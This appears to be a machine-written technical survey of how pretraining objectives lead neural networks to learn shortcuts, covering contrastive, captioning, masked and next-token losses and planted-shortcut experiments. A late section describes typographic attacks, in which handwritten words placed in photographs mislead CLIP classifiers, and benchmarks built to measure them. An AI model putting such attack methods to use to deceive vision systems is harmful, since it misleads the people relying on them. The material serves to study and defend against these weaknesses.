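# How pretraining objectives shape the shortcuts a model learns

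## Pretraining objectives, shortcuts and how the two are compared

Developers train most large neural networks in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network learns from a large, general body of text or images through a task that needs no hand-made labels, such as predicting the next word or matching a picture to its caption. In the second, developers adapt the network to a narrower job. The pretraining objective is the loss that the first stage minimizes, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Developers rarely want the pretraining task done for its own sake. They choose it hoping that a network can do well at it only by learning something generally useful, which isn't the case if the task has an easier solution.

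Easier solutions can be hard to foresee. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, cut pairs of neighbouring patches out of photographs and trained a network to tell which of eight positions (directly above, lower left and so on) the second patch had held relative to the first. Recognizing a cat's ear and a cat's cheek makes this easy, so the task looked like a way to teach a network about objects. To block the shortcuts they foresaw, they left a gap of about half a patch between the patches and added some random jitter, so that lines and textures didn't run straight across the border. The network still found a shortcut in the colour fringes that camera lenses produce. Lenses bend colours by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras this shrinks the green channel toward the middle of the picture, leaving faint green and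 magenta fringes. The network could use these fringes to tell where on the lens each patch came from, and so work out the patches' relative position without knowing what the picture showed.

To confirm this, they trained another network to give a patch's absolute coordinates. On the tenth of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always answering "the centre". Stripping out the green-magenta signal raised the error to 0.321. (Picking the best tenth flatters the network, which may be part of why 0.321 still beats chance.)

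Reading position from the fringes is a shortcut, a rule that lowers the training loss but fails when conditions change because it isn't based on what the task is about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort the rules a network might learn by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data from a different source, so a standard test set, drawn at random from the same pool as the training data, can't reveal it. In one of their examples, a classifier detected pneumonia well in X-rays from familiar hospitals but poorly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there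 in its predictions.

A core feature determines the right answer (the shape of a cow), while a spurious feature merely goes along with it in the training data (the grass underneath). Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal version. They split the input into two parts and require, for a target $y$,

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \;\text{ in deployment.}$$

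Under this definition, the spurious part of the input adds information about the answer during training, beyond what the core part gives, and adds none afterwards. This is narrower than common usage. If the core feature fully determines the answer, as when the label is the object's shape, no other feature can add information, so nothing in the input counts as spurious. Networks take shortcuts in that situation too, so the broader common usage is more useful.

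Shortcuts are harder to define in pretraining because nobody knows yet what people will use the network for. A watermark, for example, is useless for recognizing animals but essential if the task is to detect watermarks. In *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) therefore define shortcuts by the pretraining task alone, as easily learned features that predict the target and let the network stop learning once it has them. They also compared four pretraining tasks on the same images. For each task, they trained a second network to make small changes to the images that hurt performance as much as possible, then looked at what it had changed. When the task was to tell which way up a picture was, the changes hid watermarks and text, along with animals' heads and feet. When the task was to match altered copies of one picture,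 the changes shifted the overall colour. For the patch-position task, the changes fell mostly on colour fringes at sharp edges, the cue that Doersch and colleagues had discovered by accident five years earlier.

### What would suffice for each objective

One question applies to any objective: what is the least information that would bring the loss down?

Contrastive training pulls the representations of matching items together and pushes others apart. CLIP, the best-known family of such models, has one encoder for images and one for captions (an encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into a vector or a set of vectors). The usual loss is InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image vectors $u_i$, caption vectors $v_i$, a similarity score $s$ and a scaling constant $\tau$,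 it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s(u_i,v_j)/\tau)}.$$

CLIP averages this with the reverse term, which matches each caption to its image. The loss is like a multiple-choice question with $N$ options. Random guessing gives a loss of $\log N$, and the loss approaches zero once the right caption scores far above the others. The model can use anything the image and caption share, including words written in the picture, as long as it distinguishes the pair from the rest of the batch. In a batch of 16,384 pairs, that takes only 14 bits, the equivalent of 14 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Learning a detail that isn't needed to tell the pairs in a batch apart barely lowers the loss.

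In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) argue that contrastive training tends to keep the information an image's captions share and suppress details that help with only one of them. For example, one caption of a photograph may mention boats and a red car, and another boats and a car on a street. An image vector that encodes only the boats and the car is consistent with both captions, while the car's color helps match only the first and the street only the second.

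A captioning objective has the model predict the caption $y$ from the image $x$, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}} = -\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x).$$

During training the model receives the true earlier tokens $y_{<t}$ instead of its own predictions, which is called teacher forcing. It can use those tokens to guess the next one without using the image. After "a man riding a", for example, "horse" is a fair guess from language alone. Researchers call this ability to predict from text the model's language prior. On average, the image can reduce the loss on token $t$ by at most the conditional mutual information $I(y_t; x \mid y_{<t})$, which is small wherever the earlier words make the next one easy to predict. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) make the same point informally in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*,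 where they suggest that the first few tokens of a caption probably contribute more to training the image encoder than the later ones. They therefore withhold the earlier tokens in 75% of training examples, so that the model must predict the whole caption at once from the image. With ten labelled images per class, a linear classifier on the resulting encoder reached 59.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo-classification benchmark, up from 57.2%. The gain is modest but consistent with the argument.

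A masked objective hides part of the input and has the model restore it from the rest. For text with a set $M$ of hidden positions,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{t\in M}\log p(x_t \mid x_{\setminus M}),$$

and for images He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, use the squared error between true and predicted pixels in the hidden patches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked image}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2.$$

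A masked language model can often fill a gap using only the tokens right next to it. The word "eigenvalue" may split into the pieces e-igen-val-ue, and if the mask covers only "igen", the model can recover it from the other three pieces without using the rest of the sentence. *PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this matters by shrinking the vocabulary of BERT, a masked language model, so that more words broke into pieces. Going from 1.08 to 2.06 tokens per word cut BERT's score on a question-answering benchmark from 79.3 to 72.8. A version that always hid whole words fell only from 79.7 to 77.6. Both versions lost the same amount of context to the longer token sequences, so most of the extra drop seems to come from the masking.

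This weakness is greater with images, because a model can usually fill in a missing patch by extending what surrounds it. Kaiming He and colleagues therefore hid 75% of the patches, whereas BERT hides 15% of tokens. As the share of hidden patches rose to 75%, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the encoder's features rose from 54.6% to 73.5%.

Next-token prediction, the objective behind GPT-style language models, is

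$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) writes the causal and masked objectives in one form, where they differ only in the context used for each prediction. The masked objective uses everything except the target, while the causal objective uses only what precedes it. The causal objective also uses teacher forcing, so the model predicts each token from the true preceding tokens. Given the pieces "e-igen-val", for example, a model needs no mathematics to supply "ue". It can use any pattern that predicts the next token from the true preceding ones, even if it could never have produced those preceding tokens unaided.

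### Why learning can stop at the simple feature

A network may learn only the minimum its objective requires, even when its data contain more. The usual explanation is that the gradient, the slope of the loss that training uses to adjust each weight, becomes small once an example is classified correctly by a wide margin. In a two-class problem with cross-entropy loss, let $\gamma$ be the margin by which the network favours the right answer. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\gamma})$, and the size of its gradient with respect to $\gamma$ is $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$. This is 0.5 for an undecided example, where $\gamma=0$, but only about 0.007 at $\gamma=5$. Once a simple feature gives most examples a large margin, those examples barely change any weights, including the ones needed to learn a harder feature.

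This effect is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line separates the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone barely separates the classes, the network ignores the vertical coordinate and draws its boundary very close to the data. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer made no difference. They define feature $i$ as starving feature $j$ when $dz_j^*/d(s_i^2)<0$, meaning that strengthening feature $i$ weakens the trained network's response $z_j^*$ to feature $j$. They prove that this happens in a linearized network with two coupled features of unequal strength.

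LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) drop the linearization in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The label depends on whether two input bits agree, so neither bit predicts it alone, while a third bit matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The weight on the third bit grows exponentially at first, then more slowly, at a rate proportional to $1-\lambda-\sigma(\bar\gamma)$, where $\sigma(\bar\gamma)$ is roughly the network's confidence in the label indicated by the third bit. Meanwhile, a factor of about $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ slows the learning of the relation between the first two bits. The trained network is right on nearly every example where the third bit matches the label and wrong on nearly every example where it does not.

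The proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink toward zero as the number of input bits grows. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, the examples that the shortcut gets wrong keep supplying gradient. In simulations with large enough $\lambda$, the network eventually learned the core feature, though it also kept the shortcut. For an idealized single neuron, the derived growth rate of the core feature is then $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. This is about 0.40 for a shortcut that fails one time in ten and 0.014 for one that fails one time in a thousand, which is nearly thirty times slower. A shortcut that fails regularly therefore delays learning of the core feature, and one that almost never fails may prevent it for an entire training run.

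These proofs cover two-class problems with cross-entropy loss. InfoNCE and token prediction also use cross-entropy, but with thousands of options, and the networks are much deeper. Masked image reconstruction uses squared error, whose gradient is proportional to the remaining error, so the argument applies to it only loosely.

Which feature counts as simple also depends on the weights training starts from. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a standard image network learned to tell dogs from cats in pictures where the animal's colour correlated with its species. The network came to rely on colour when it started from random weights, but relied more on species when it had been pretrained on ImageNet. Because ImageNet contains many labelled dogs and cats, this result is not evidence for one objective over another. It does suggest how an objective could matter long after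 pretraining, by determining which features are already available when the next stage begins.

### How researchers measure shortcut use

A model can score well on an ordinary test using either a shortcut or the intended rule, so researchers build tests on which the two give different answers. In a cue-conflict test, each input carries two cues that point to different answers. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses four shapes and four textures, with shape as the label. After training on data where texture was highly predictive, a small convolutional network scored 0.894 when the cues agreed and 0.056 when they conflicted. The second score is well below the 0.25 expected from guessing because the network was following texture. The same network scored 0.812 under conflict when it saw random textures first, so it was capable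 of learning shape.

Another option is to remove or alter a cue, but this can also change the right answer or make the input meaningless. Tanaka and colleagues avoid this problem with models that predict which of two optimization algorithms will do better on a problem. They distort the problem's numerical values in a way that provably leaves both algorithms' behaviour unchanged. One model's $R^2$, the share of variance it explains, fell from 0.85 to 0.23 under this distortion. A model restricted to features that the distortion doesn't affect stayed at 0.45.

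To measure worst-group accuracy, a tester sorts existing examples into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and reports the lowest accuracy among them. If a spurious feature points to the wrong label in 5% of examples, a network that relies only on that feature scores 95% on average but zero on its worst group. However, someone has to know the spurious feature beforehand and label the examples for it.

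Researchers who plant a cue in the training data know which feature could serve as a shortcut. Minderer and colleagues pretrained a network to predict how far each image had been rotated, and drew a small arrow in the corner that gave away the answer. A classifier built on the resulting features correctly identified the object in 17.8% of test images, compared with 81.8% without the arrow. The arrow was perfectly reliable and trivial to detect, unlike most natural cues. The experiment therefore shows that the objective permits a shortcut, but it is much weaker evidence of how often networks take one on ordinary data.

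### What a controlled comparison must hold fixed

When two released models score differently on one of these tests, most of the gap can come from their data and training recipes rather than their objectives. On a benchmark of car models, again with ten labelled images per class, OpenAI's released CLIP model scored 70.2%, while a captioning model of the same size trained by Tschannen and colleagues scored 86.6%, a gap of 16.4 points. Tschannen and colleagues also trained a contrastive model on the captioner's data, and it scored 82.9%. The objective therefore accounts for fewer than four points of the gap, and the data and training recipe account for the rest.

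A controlled comparison of pretraining objectives changes only the objective. The data must stay the same because different datasets offer different shortcuts. When Minderer and colleagues moved from ImageNet to video frames, for example, overlaid text became a more important cue. The architecture must also stay the same because it affects which shortcuts a model can learn. Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network to tell stars from moons, and it classified them by where each had appeared in the training images. A convolutional network's design would have prevented it from learning that rule.

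Augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring of training images, is hard to equalize across pretraining objectives because the same setting can favour one of them. Contrastive training on images alone depends heavily on augmentation, since the alterations define which differences the representation should ignore. For the masked model of He and colleagues, leaving it out reduced accuracy by less than a point after fine-tuning (further training of the whole network on the target task).

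Compute raises a similar problem, because an experimenter can equalize the tokens a model sees or the tokens it learns to predict, but not both. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) equalized the tokens seen, training every language model on 168 billion tokens of the same text with a similar compute budget. Next-token prediction computes a loss on every token, whereas their masked objective did so on about 18% of them. They treated this difference as part of each objective.

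Comparisons between objectives also depend on the readout, the method for getting answers out of the pretrained encoder. He et al. deepened the decoder, which they discard after pretraining, from one block to eight. Accuracy with a linear classifier rose from 65.5% to 73.5%, while accuracy after fine-tuning barely changed, from 84.8% to 84.9%. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) compares four families of objectives on one architecture for grading gemstones. Contrastive features separated the grades better with a linear classifier, but features from masked reconstruction did better with a nonlinear one. A linear test alone can therefore miss information that the encoder stores in another form.

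Comparing objectives at identical settings is not always fair, either. Levine and colleagues argued that masking whole multi-word phrases works better than masking random tokens, and at BERT's usual masking rate of 15%, it does. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig and colleagues, 2022) compared the methods at their own best masking rates and found that random masking did as well or better. Raising the rate to 40% makes a random mask about eight times as likely to cover a whole phrase, which blocks much the same shortcut, though more crudely.

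Even a careful comparison of pretraining objectives leaves some difference in architecture, because each objective needs components of its own. The captioner and the contrastive model of Tschannen and colleagues were closely matched, with 192 and 197 million parameters, and took 454 and 444 chip-hours per billion examples. The captioner still needed a decoder to write captions, and the contrastive model needed a second encoder to read them.

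## Contrastive training with a planted shortcut

InfoNCE only requires a model to tell the matching pair from the rest of the batch. If both members of each pair carried the same random number, the model could use that number to find the match, even though it is unrelated to the picture. Researchers can therefore plant such numbers, control how much they reveal about the match, and check what else the model still learns.

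Suppose each of the $N$ pairs in a batch gets a random code of $k$ bits, and the encoders register nothing but that code. The right caption always carries the image's code. Each of the other $N-1$ captions carries the same code by chance with probability $1/2^k$, so on average $(N-1)/2^k$ of them tie with the right one. The best the encoders can do is give all the tied captions the same high score and every other caption a very low one. The probability then splits evenly among the ties, and the loss is roughly

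$$\mathcal{L}(k)\approx\ln\left(1+\frac{N-1}{2^k}\right).$$

For $N=128$, the formula gives 4.85 with no code, 2.19 with four bits and 0.12 with ten. The true average is a little lower, about 0.08 at ten bits, because the number of ties varies from image to image. Seven bits are enough to give each of the 128 pairs its own code, but random codes collide, so the formula still gives 0.69.

The gradient shrinks along with the loss. Training pulls a matching pair together with a strength proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right caption. The value of $1-p$ is 0.99 for a model that guesses among 128 captions, and averages about 0.06 for a model that reads a ten-bit code. Little gradient is left to teach the encoders what the picture shows, the same gradient starvation seen in two-class problems. Doubling the batch size $N$ offsets only one extra bit of the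 code.

### Feature suppression in image models

The first experiments of this kind used only images. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) used SimCLR, a contrastive method that randomly crops and recolours each image twice and treats the two copies as the matching pair. They added channels to the usual red, green and blue that held a random integer in binary, identical at every pixel and in both copies. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the colour channels completely. Other contrastive losses and larger batches didn't prevent this. The researchers estimated that handling 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images, which fits the rule of one bit per doubling of batch size.

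The only comparison across objectives used handwritten digits. The extra bits barely hurt a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short vector and then reconstructs the image from it, even though it was the same size as the contrastive model. This is probably because a random number identifies an image without carrying any information about its pixels, so it doesn't help reconstruct them. This is close to a controlled comparison, but handwritten digits are easy and it tested only one reconstruction method.

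The competing feature can also be a natural one. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues placed two handwritten digits on one canvas, kept the first at 20 by 20 pixels and enlarged the second. When both digits were the same size, a linear classifier on SimCLR's features recognized the first 98.7% of the time. This fell to 87.5% when the second digit measured 50 by 50 pixels and to 24.9% at 60 by 60, not far above the 16.6% that an untrained network reached. Accuracy on the second digit stayed near 99%. A network trained with labels kept about 99% accuracy on both digits, but its labels required it to learn both.

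Researchers call this feature suppression. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) define an encoder as suppressing a feature if its output vectors have the same distribution for every value of that feature. They prove that an encoder can suppress features even when it fully minimizes the loss. With unlimited negatives (the non-matching items in a batch), the InfoNCE loss is at its minimum when matching items get identical vectors and the vectors as a whole are spread evenly over a sphere. If images are built from several independent features, each spread evenly over its own sphere, an encoder that outputs only the first feature reaches this minimum, and so does one that outputs only the second.

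Real features carry much less information than this. A colour with ten possible values supplies 3.3 bits, which isn't enough to separate a large batch, so a model can usually lower its loss by learning other features too. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on synthetic images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to be better at recognising colour and worse at recognising shape and texture. On photographs with digits pasted over them, a lower loss went with better digit recognition and worse object recognition. The pretraining loss is therefore an unreliable guide to which of two encoders is better, even when both were trained on the same data.

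Their remedy, implicit feature modification (IFM), makes the matching task harder by subtracting a small amount $\varepsilon$ from the right answer's score $s^+$ and adding it to each wrong answer's score $s_j$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IFM}}=-\log\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{(s_j+\varepsilon)/\tau}}.$$

This multiplies the weight of every wrong answer by $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ relative to the right one. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor is 2.7 at $\tau=0.2$ and 55 at $\tau=0.05$. A pair that the encoder already separates by an easy feature therefore keeps producing gradient, some of which may go into learning other features. Training on the average of this loss and the ordinary one improved colour, shape and texture together at every temperature $\tau$ tested. Gains on natural images were smaller. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from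 80.4% to at most 81.1%.

### Numbers planted in images and captions

Bleeker and colleagues applied the planted code to image-caption training, using two standard datasets, Flickr30k with 31,000 images and MS-COCO with 123,287, both with five captions per image. They placed six handwritten digits across the top of every image and added the same digits to the end of its captions, so the caption of a baseball photograph might end in "1 0 1 9 9 2". They used a new handwriting sample for each digit every time, which kept the models from memorizing particular strokes.

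They fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model on these data and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch, both with InfoNCE. They then tested how well each model retrieved the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The score adds up the percentages of searches in which the right item ranked first, in the top five and in the top ten, in both directions, so a perfect model gets 600.

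When every image had its own number, both models scored perfectly on test data that also carried numbers. Without the numbers, VSE++ fell from 409.0 to 3.4 on Flickr30k and from 363.8 to 0.7 on MS-COCO, about chance level. As far as this test shows, it had learned only to read the numbers. CLIP fell from 543.5 to 436.2 on Flickr30k and from 447.5 to 149.4 on MS-COCO. Both of these lower scores were below what CLIP achieved before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had suppressed features the model already had.

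Several controls rule out the simpler explanations that the digits covered up something important or confused the text encoder. Adding digits to only the images or only the captions did not lower CLIP's scores and lowered VSE++'s very little. Giving every pair the same number did not hurt CLIP either. In further runs, Bleeker and colleagues drew the numbers at random from a range of $2^n$ values. The more bits they allowed, the further the scores without numbers fell, as expected from the formula for $\mathcal{L}(k)$.

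The collapse went further than their theory required, because VSE++ lost even the content that all of an image's captions share. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test what happens to details that only one caption mentions, since all five captions of an image carried the same number.

They also tested two remedies, IFM and latent target decoding (LTD). LTD adds a second objective, in which the model must use its caption vector to reconstruct the vector that a separate, already trained sentence encoder produces for the same caption. The model could not do this from a caption vector that held only a number. The table shows retrieval scores on test data without numbers.

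| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers, InfoNCE | With LTD added | With IFM added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

(The IFM runs had InfoNCE baselines of their own, all within about ten points of those shown.)

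IFM recovered a little over half of what CLIP had lost on Flickr30k and about a quarter on MS-COCO, but it did not help VSE++. This is plausibly because IFM only requires a wider gap between right and wrong answers. CLIP could use its other features to widen the gap, whereas a model that started without them could widen it by reading the numbers more confidently. LTD helped both models, especially VSE++, which rose from nothing to two thirds of its normal score on Flickr30k. This suggests that a different objective can protect features that InfoNCE does not. However, LTD also brings in knowledge from a sentence encoder trained on other data, so the result is not purely a comparison of objectives.

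A unique number in every pair is about as easy a shortcut as a model could be given. Ordinary captions contain nothing as reliable, although text printed in a photograph and repeated in its caption comes close. These results therefore put an upper limit on the damage. They don't measure how much occurs without a planted shortcut, but two papers from 2026 found such cases by accident.

### Two shortcuts that nobody planted

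Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a language model in separate blocks so that computers with slow connections could share the work (*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*). Each block needs its own training loss because no gradient passes between blocks. They tried a contrastive loss on the first block of a two-block model with 125 million parameters. The loss rewarded matching the block's output at one point in a text to its output at a later point, rather than to its outputs elsewhere in the same text. They hoped this would teach the block to anticipate what comes next.

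A transformer's internal vectors encode each token's position in the text, and position alone was enough to identify the correct answer. The contrastive loss fell as low as 0.09, compared with 8.3 for random guessing among about 4,000 candidates. The first block's output came to encode little besides position, so the second block could extract almost nothing useful from it. The full model's next-token loss stalled at about 7.25, while models whose first block was trained on next-token prediction reached about 2.9.

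They then took the negatives from other texts, at the same position as the right answer. Every candidate now had the same position, so position alone could not bring the loss below about 2.8, the value for guessing among 16 candidates. They also added next-token prediction back as a second loss. The contrastive loss still fell to about 0.5. This time the block had learned a rough fingerprint of each document. Four bits of fingerprint are enough to tell 16 documents apart, so the block still did not need to predict the future.

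The second run also gives a fairly clean comparison of objectives. The finished model's next-token loss was 2.925 when the first block's objective included the contrastive loss, 2.799 when that block was trained on next-token prediction alone, and 2.771 when the whole network was trained in the ordinary way. Moon and colleagues ran each configuration only once, but the gap of 0.126 between the first two is about fifty times the variation they saw between two identical runs. The contrastive loss made the model worse because its shortcut degraded the representation that next-token prediction would otherwise have built.

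The other case involves CLIP, which originally accepted at most 77 tokens of text. Other researchers built Long-CLIP to handle longer text by fine-tuning CLIP on 1.2 million images with captions that average about 169 tokens. Nearly all of these captions open with a sentence that summarizes the whole image, then give the details. Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) found in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* that Long-CLIP depends heavily on that opening sentence. On DOCCI, a benchmark of detailed captions, swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered its accuracy at finding the right image by 9.7 points, and deleting the first sentence lowered it by 17.1 points. On average, an image's vector was slightly closer to the vector of the summary alone (similarity 0.320) than to that of the full caption (0.308).

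Deleting a sentence also deletes information, so the 17.1 points are weak evidence of a shortcut. The swap is a better test because the caption keeps all its content. Its result is unsurprising given how little information is needed to identify a pair. In a batch of 256 pairs, the size Lavoie and colleagues used for their own training, eight well-chosen bits are enough, and a sentence about three giraffes in a zoo enclosure will usually supply them. Later details about the fence or the trees do little more to identify the pair.

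InfoNCE is only one of the causes here. Long-CLIP also trains with a second loss that matches images to the summary sentence alone, which directly rewards attention to the opening. CLIP had also been pretrained on short captions. Lavoie and colleagues found that putting filler such as "This is a photo." before a caption hurt every model they tried. It most hurt SigLIP and SigLIP2, which use a different contrastive loss that treats each image-caption pair separately.

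Lavoie and colleagues fixed much of the problem without changing the form of the loss, by replacing the summary in that second loss with the rest of the caption. On Urban1k, a benchmark of street scenes, this raised accuracy from 82.7% to 92.6% with the same length of training. Two further changes, sampling sentences at random and shifting captions to later positions, raised it only to 93.0%. In the final model, swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, compared with 9.7 points before the changes.

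### Whether harder negatives remove shortcuts or replace them

A feature can serve as a shortcut in contrastive training only if matching items share it and most negatives don't. Developers can therefore block a shortcut in two ways. They can change the matching items so that they no longer share the feature. SimCLR does this by randomly recolouring its two copies of each photograph, because otherwise the model could match them by overall colour and learn less about the object. Developers can also choose negatives that share the feature, so that it no longer distinguishes the match from the negatives. Moon and colleagues did this by taking all candidates from the same position.

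The second method has a drawback, which Robinson and colleagues prove for the same idealized setting as before. If every item in a batch has the same value of some feature, an encoder that minimizes InfoNCE must suppress that feature, because the loss is lower when the items of each batch are spread over the whole sphere. A batch of red objects has to fill the sphere, and so does a batch of blue ones, so the vectors don't encode colour. Making a feature useless for matching therefore removes it from the representation, which is fine if the feature is a watermark but harmful if it is something a later task might need.

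Their experiments show a milder form of the same trade-off. They made the task harder either by lowering the temperature, which gives more weight to the negatives most similar to the right answer, or by sampling such negatives more often. The encoders represented colour well and shape and texture poorly with easy settings, and the reverse with hard ones. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a lower temperature slightly reduced the effect of their planted bits but produced worse features when there were no planted bits.

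So harder negatives on their own mostly replace one feature with another. Whether this is progress depends on which feature the developers wanted, and they can't choose suitable negatives without first knowing the shortcut. A mixture of easy and hard negatives looks more promising in theory. If half the wrong captions in a batch of 128 carry the image's own code, the code alone can't bring the loss below about 4.17, however many bits it has, and the model needs another feature to lower it further. The code still helps rule out the other half, so training doesn't force the model to discard it. But the settings Robinson and colleagues tried also mixed easy and hard negatives to varying degrees, and they still found a trade-off.

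The composition of the data can matter more than its amount. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) examines models trained contrastively to match sounds with descriptions. Adding examples that explicitly described a suppressed attribute did not restore it, but restructuring the data so that the model needed the attribute to tell items apart did. For language models, Moon and colleagues suggest that contrastive training might work if the negatives controlled for both position and document. They did not design such a scheme, and it could introduce a third shortcut, as their first repair introduced a second.

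## CLIP and text written in images

A sticky note reading "taxi", placed next to a clock, can make CLIP classify the photograph as a taxi. Researchers call this a typographic attack, and anyone with a pen can carry it out without knowing anything about the model. In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues credit the attack to Gabriel Goh and colleagues, who in 2021 also found neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept whether a picture shows it or contains the word for it. Words printed in a picture and repeated in its caption work much like the numbers that Bleeker and colleagues added, except that the web is already full of such pairs.

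CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its image vector with a text vector for each candidate label, built from phrases such as "a photo of a clock", and choosing the most similar one. *SCAM*, a benchmark by Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), contains 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Nine people took the photographs, which cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words or short phrases. For a clock beside the word "taxi", CLIP gave "taxi" a probability of 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%. Every photograph has two altered copies, one that hides the writing under a patch of the note's own colour and one that replaces it with the same word in a computer font. The rest of the scene stays the same, so any difference in accuracy between versions must come from the writing. The model chooses between the object's name and the written word,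 so guessing scores 50%.

Most of the 99 contrastive models tested scored above 97% with the writing hidden. Accuracy fell by 26 points on average when the handwriting was visible, and by 36 points with the typed word. OpenAI's original CLIP models did especially badly. One of the largest scored 33.9%, so its answers matched the note about twice as often as the object. Bigger notes reduced accuracy more, while model size made no clear difference. Models that divide the image into smaller patches tended to do worse, probably because small patches make handwriting easier to read.

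### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, looked for the source of this tendency in LAION-2B, a public collection of image-caption pairs from the web used to train many CLIP models. They ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion of its images and found text in 54.6%. In a third of all the images, at least one recognized word also appeared in the caption, which they call a parrot caption. Images with such captions are typically book covers, posters, advertisements and presentation slides.

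An encoder can usually match a book cover to its caption in a batch by reading the title, whatever else the cover shows. But in two thirds of the pairs, the image and caption had no detected word in common, so an encoder can't get the loss very low by reading alone. That is probably why CLIP also recognizes objects well, while VSE++ did not when every image-caption pair carried its own number.

Lin and colleagues tested how much CLIP relies on printed words by erasing them from images and filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels. They used OpenAI's model to measure the CLIP score, which is the similarity between an image's vector and its caption's vector. For images with text, the average score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Erasing areas shaped like the text in other images lowered it only to 0.326, so missing pixels explain about a quarter of the drop. When they erased only the words that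 the caption repeats, the score still fell to 0.299, compared with 0.334 for randomly placed text-shaped areas. Nearly all of the effect therefore comes from the match between the printed words and the caption.

These small differences have a large effect because $\tau$ in InfoNCE is about 0.01 for the released CLIP models. A difference of 0.038 between two captions changes the odds between them by a factor of $e^{3.8}$, or roughly 45.

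LAION-2B has so many parrot captions partly because its makers filtered it with OpenAI's CLIP, discarding pairs with a CLIP score below 0.28. This filter favours pictures whose text matches the caption, so one model's shortcut can end up in the next model's training data. In LAION-2B, 15.4% of caption words appeared in the picture, compared with 6.2% in CC12M, a smaller web collection built without CLIP. The two collections differ in other ways too, so the filter may not account for the whole gap. A CLIP model trained on LAION-2B matched pictures of single words to those words more strongly than OpenAI's original did, with an average similarity of 0.368 against 0.317.

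Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on different subsets of LAION-2B, using the same loss and settings. The table gives one architecture's ImageNet accuracy after training on three million pairs of each kind.

| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% |
| No text in the image | 22.8% |
| Text in every image | 7.1% |
| Text in every image, none of it in the caption | 19.3% |
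| Text in every image, at least 30% of caption words in the image | 3.1% |
| Text in every image, all caption words in the image | 1.2% |

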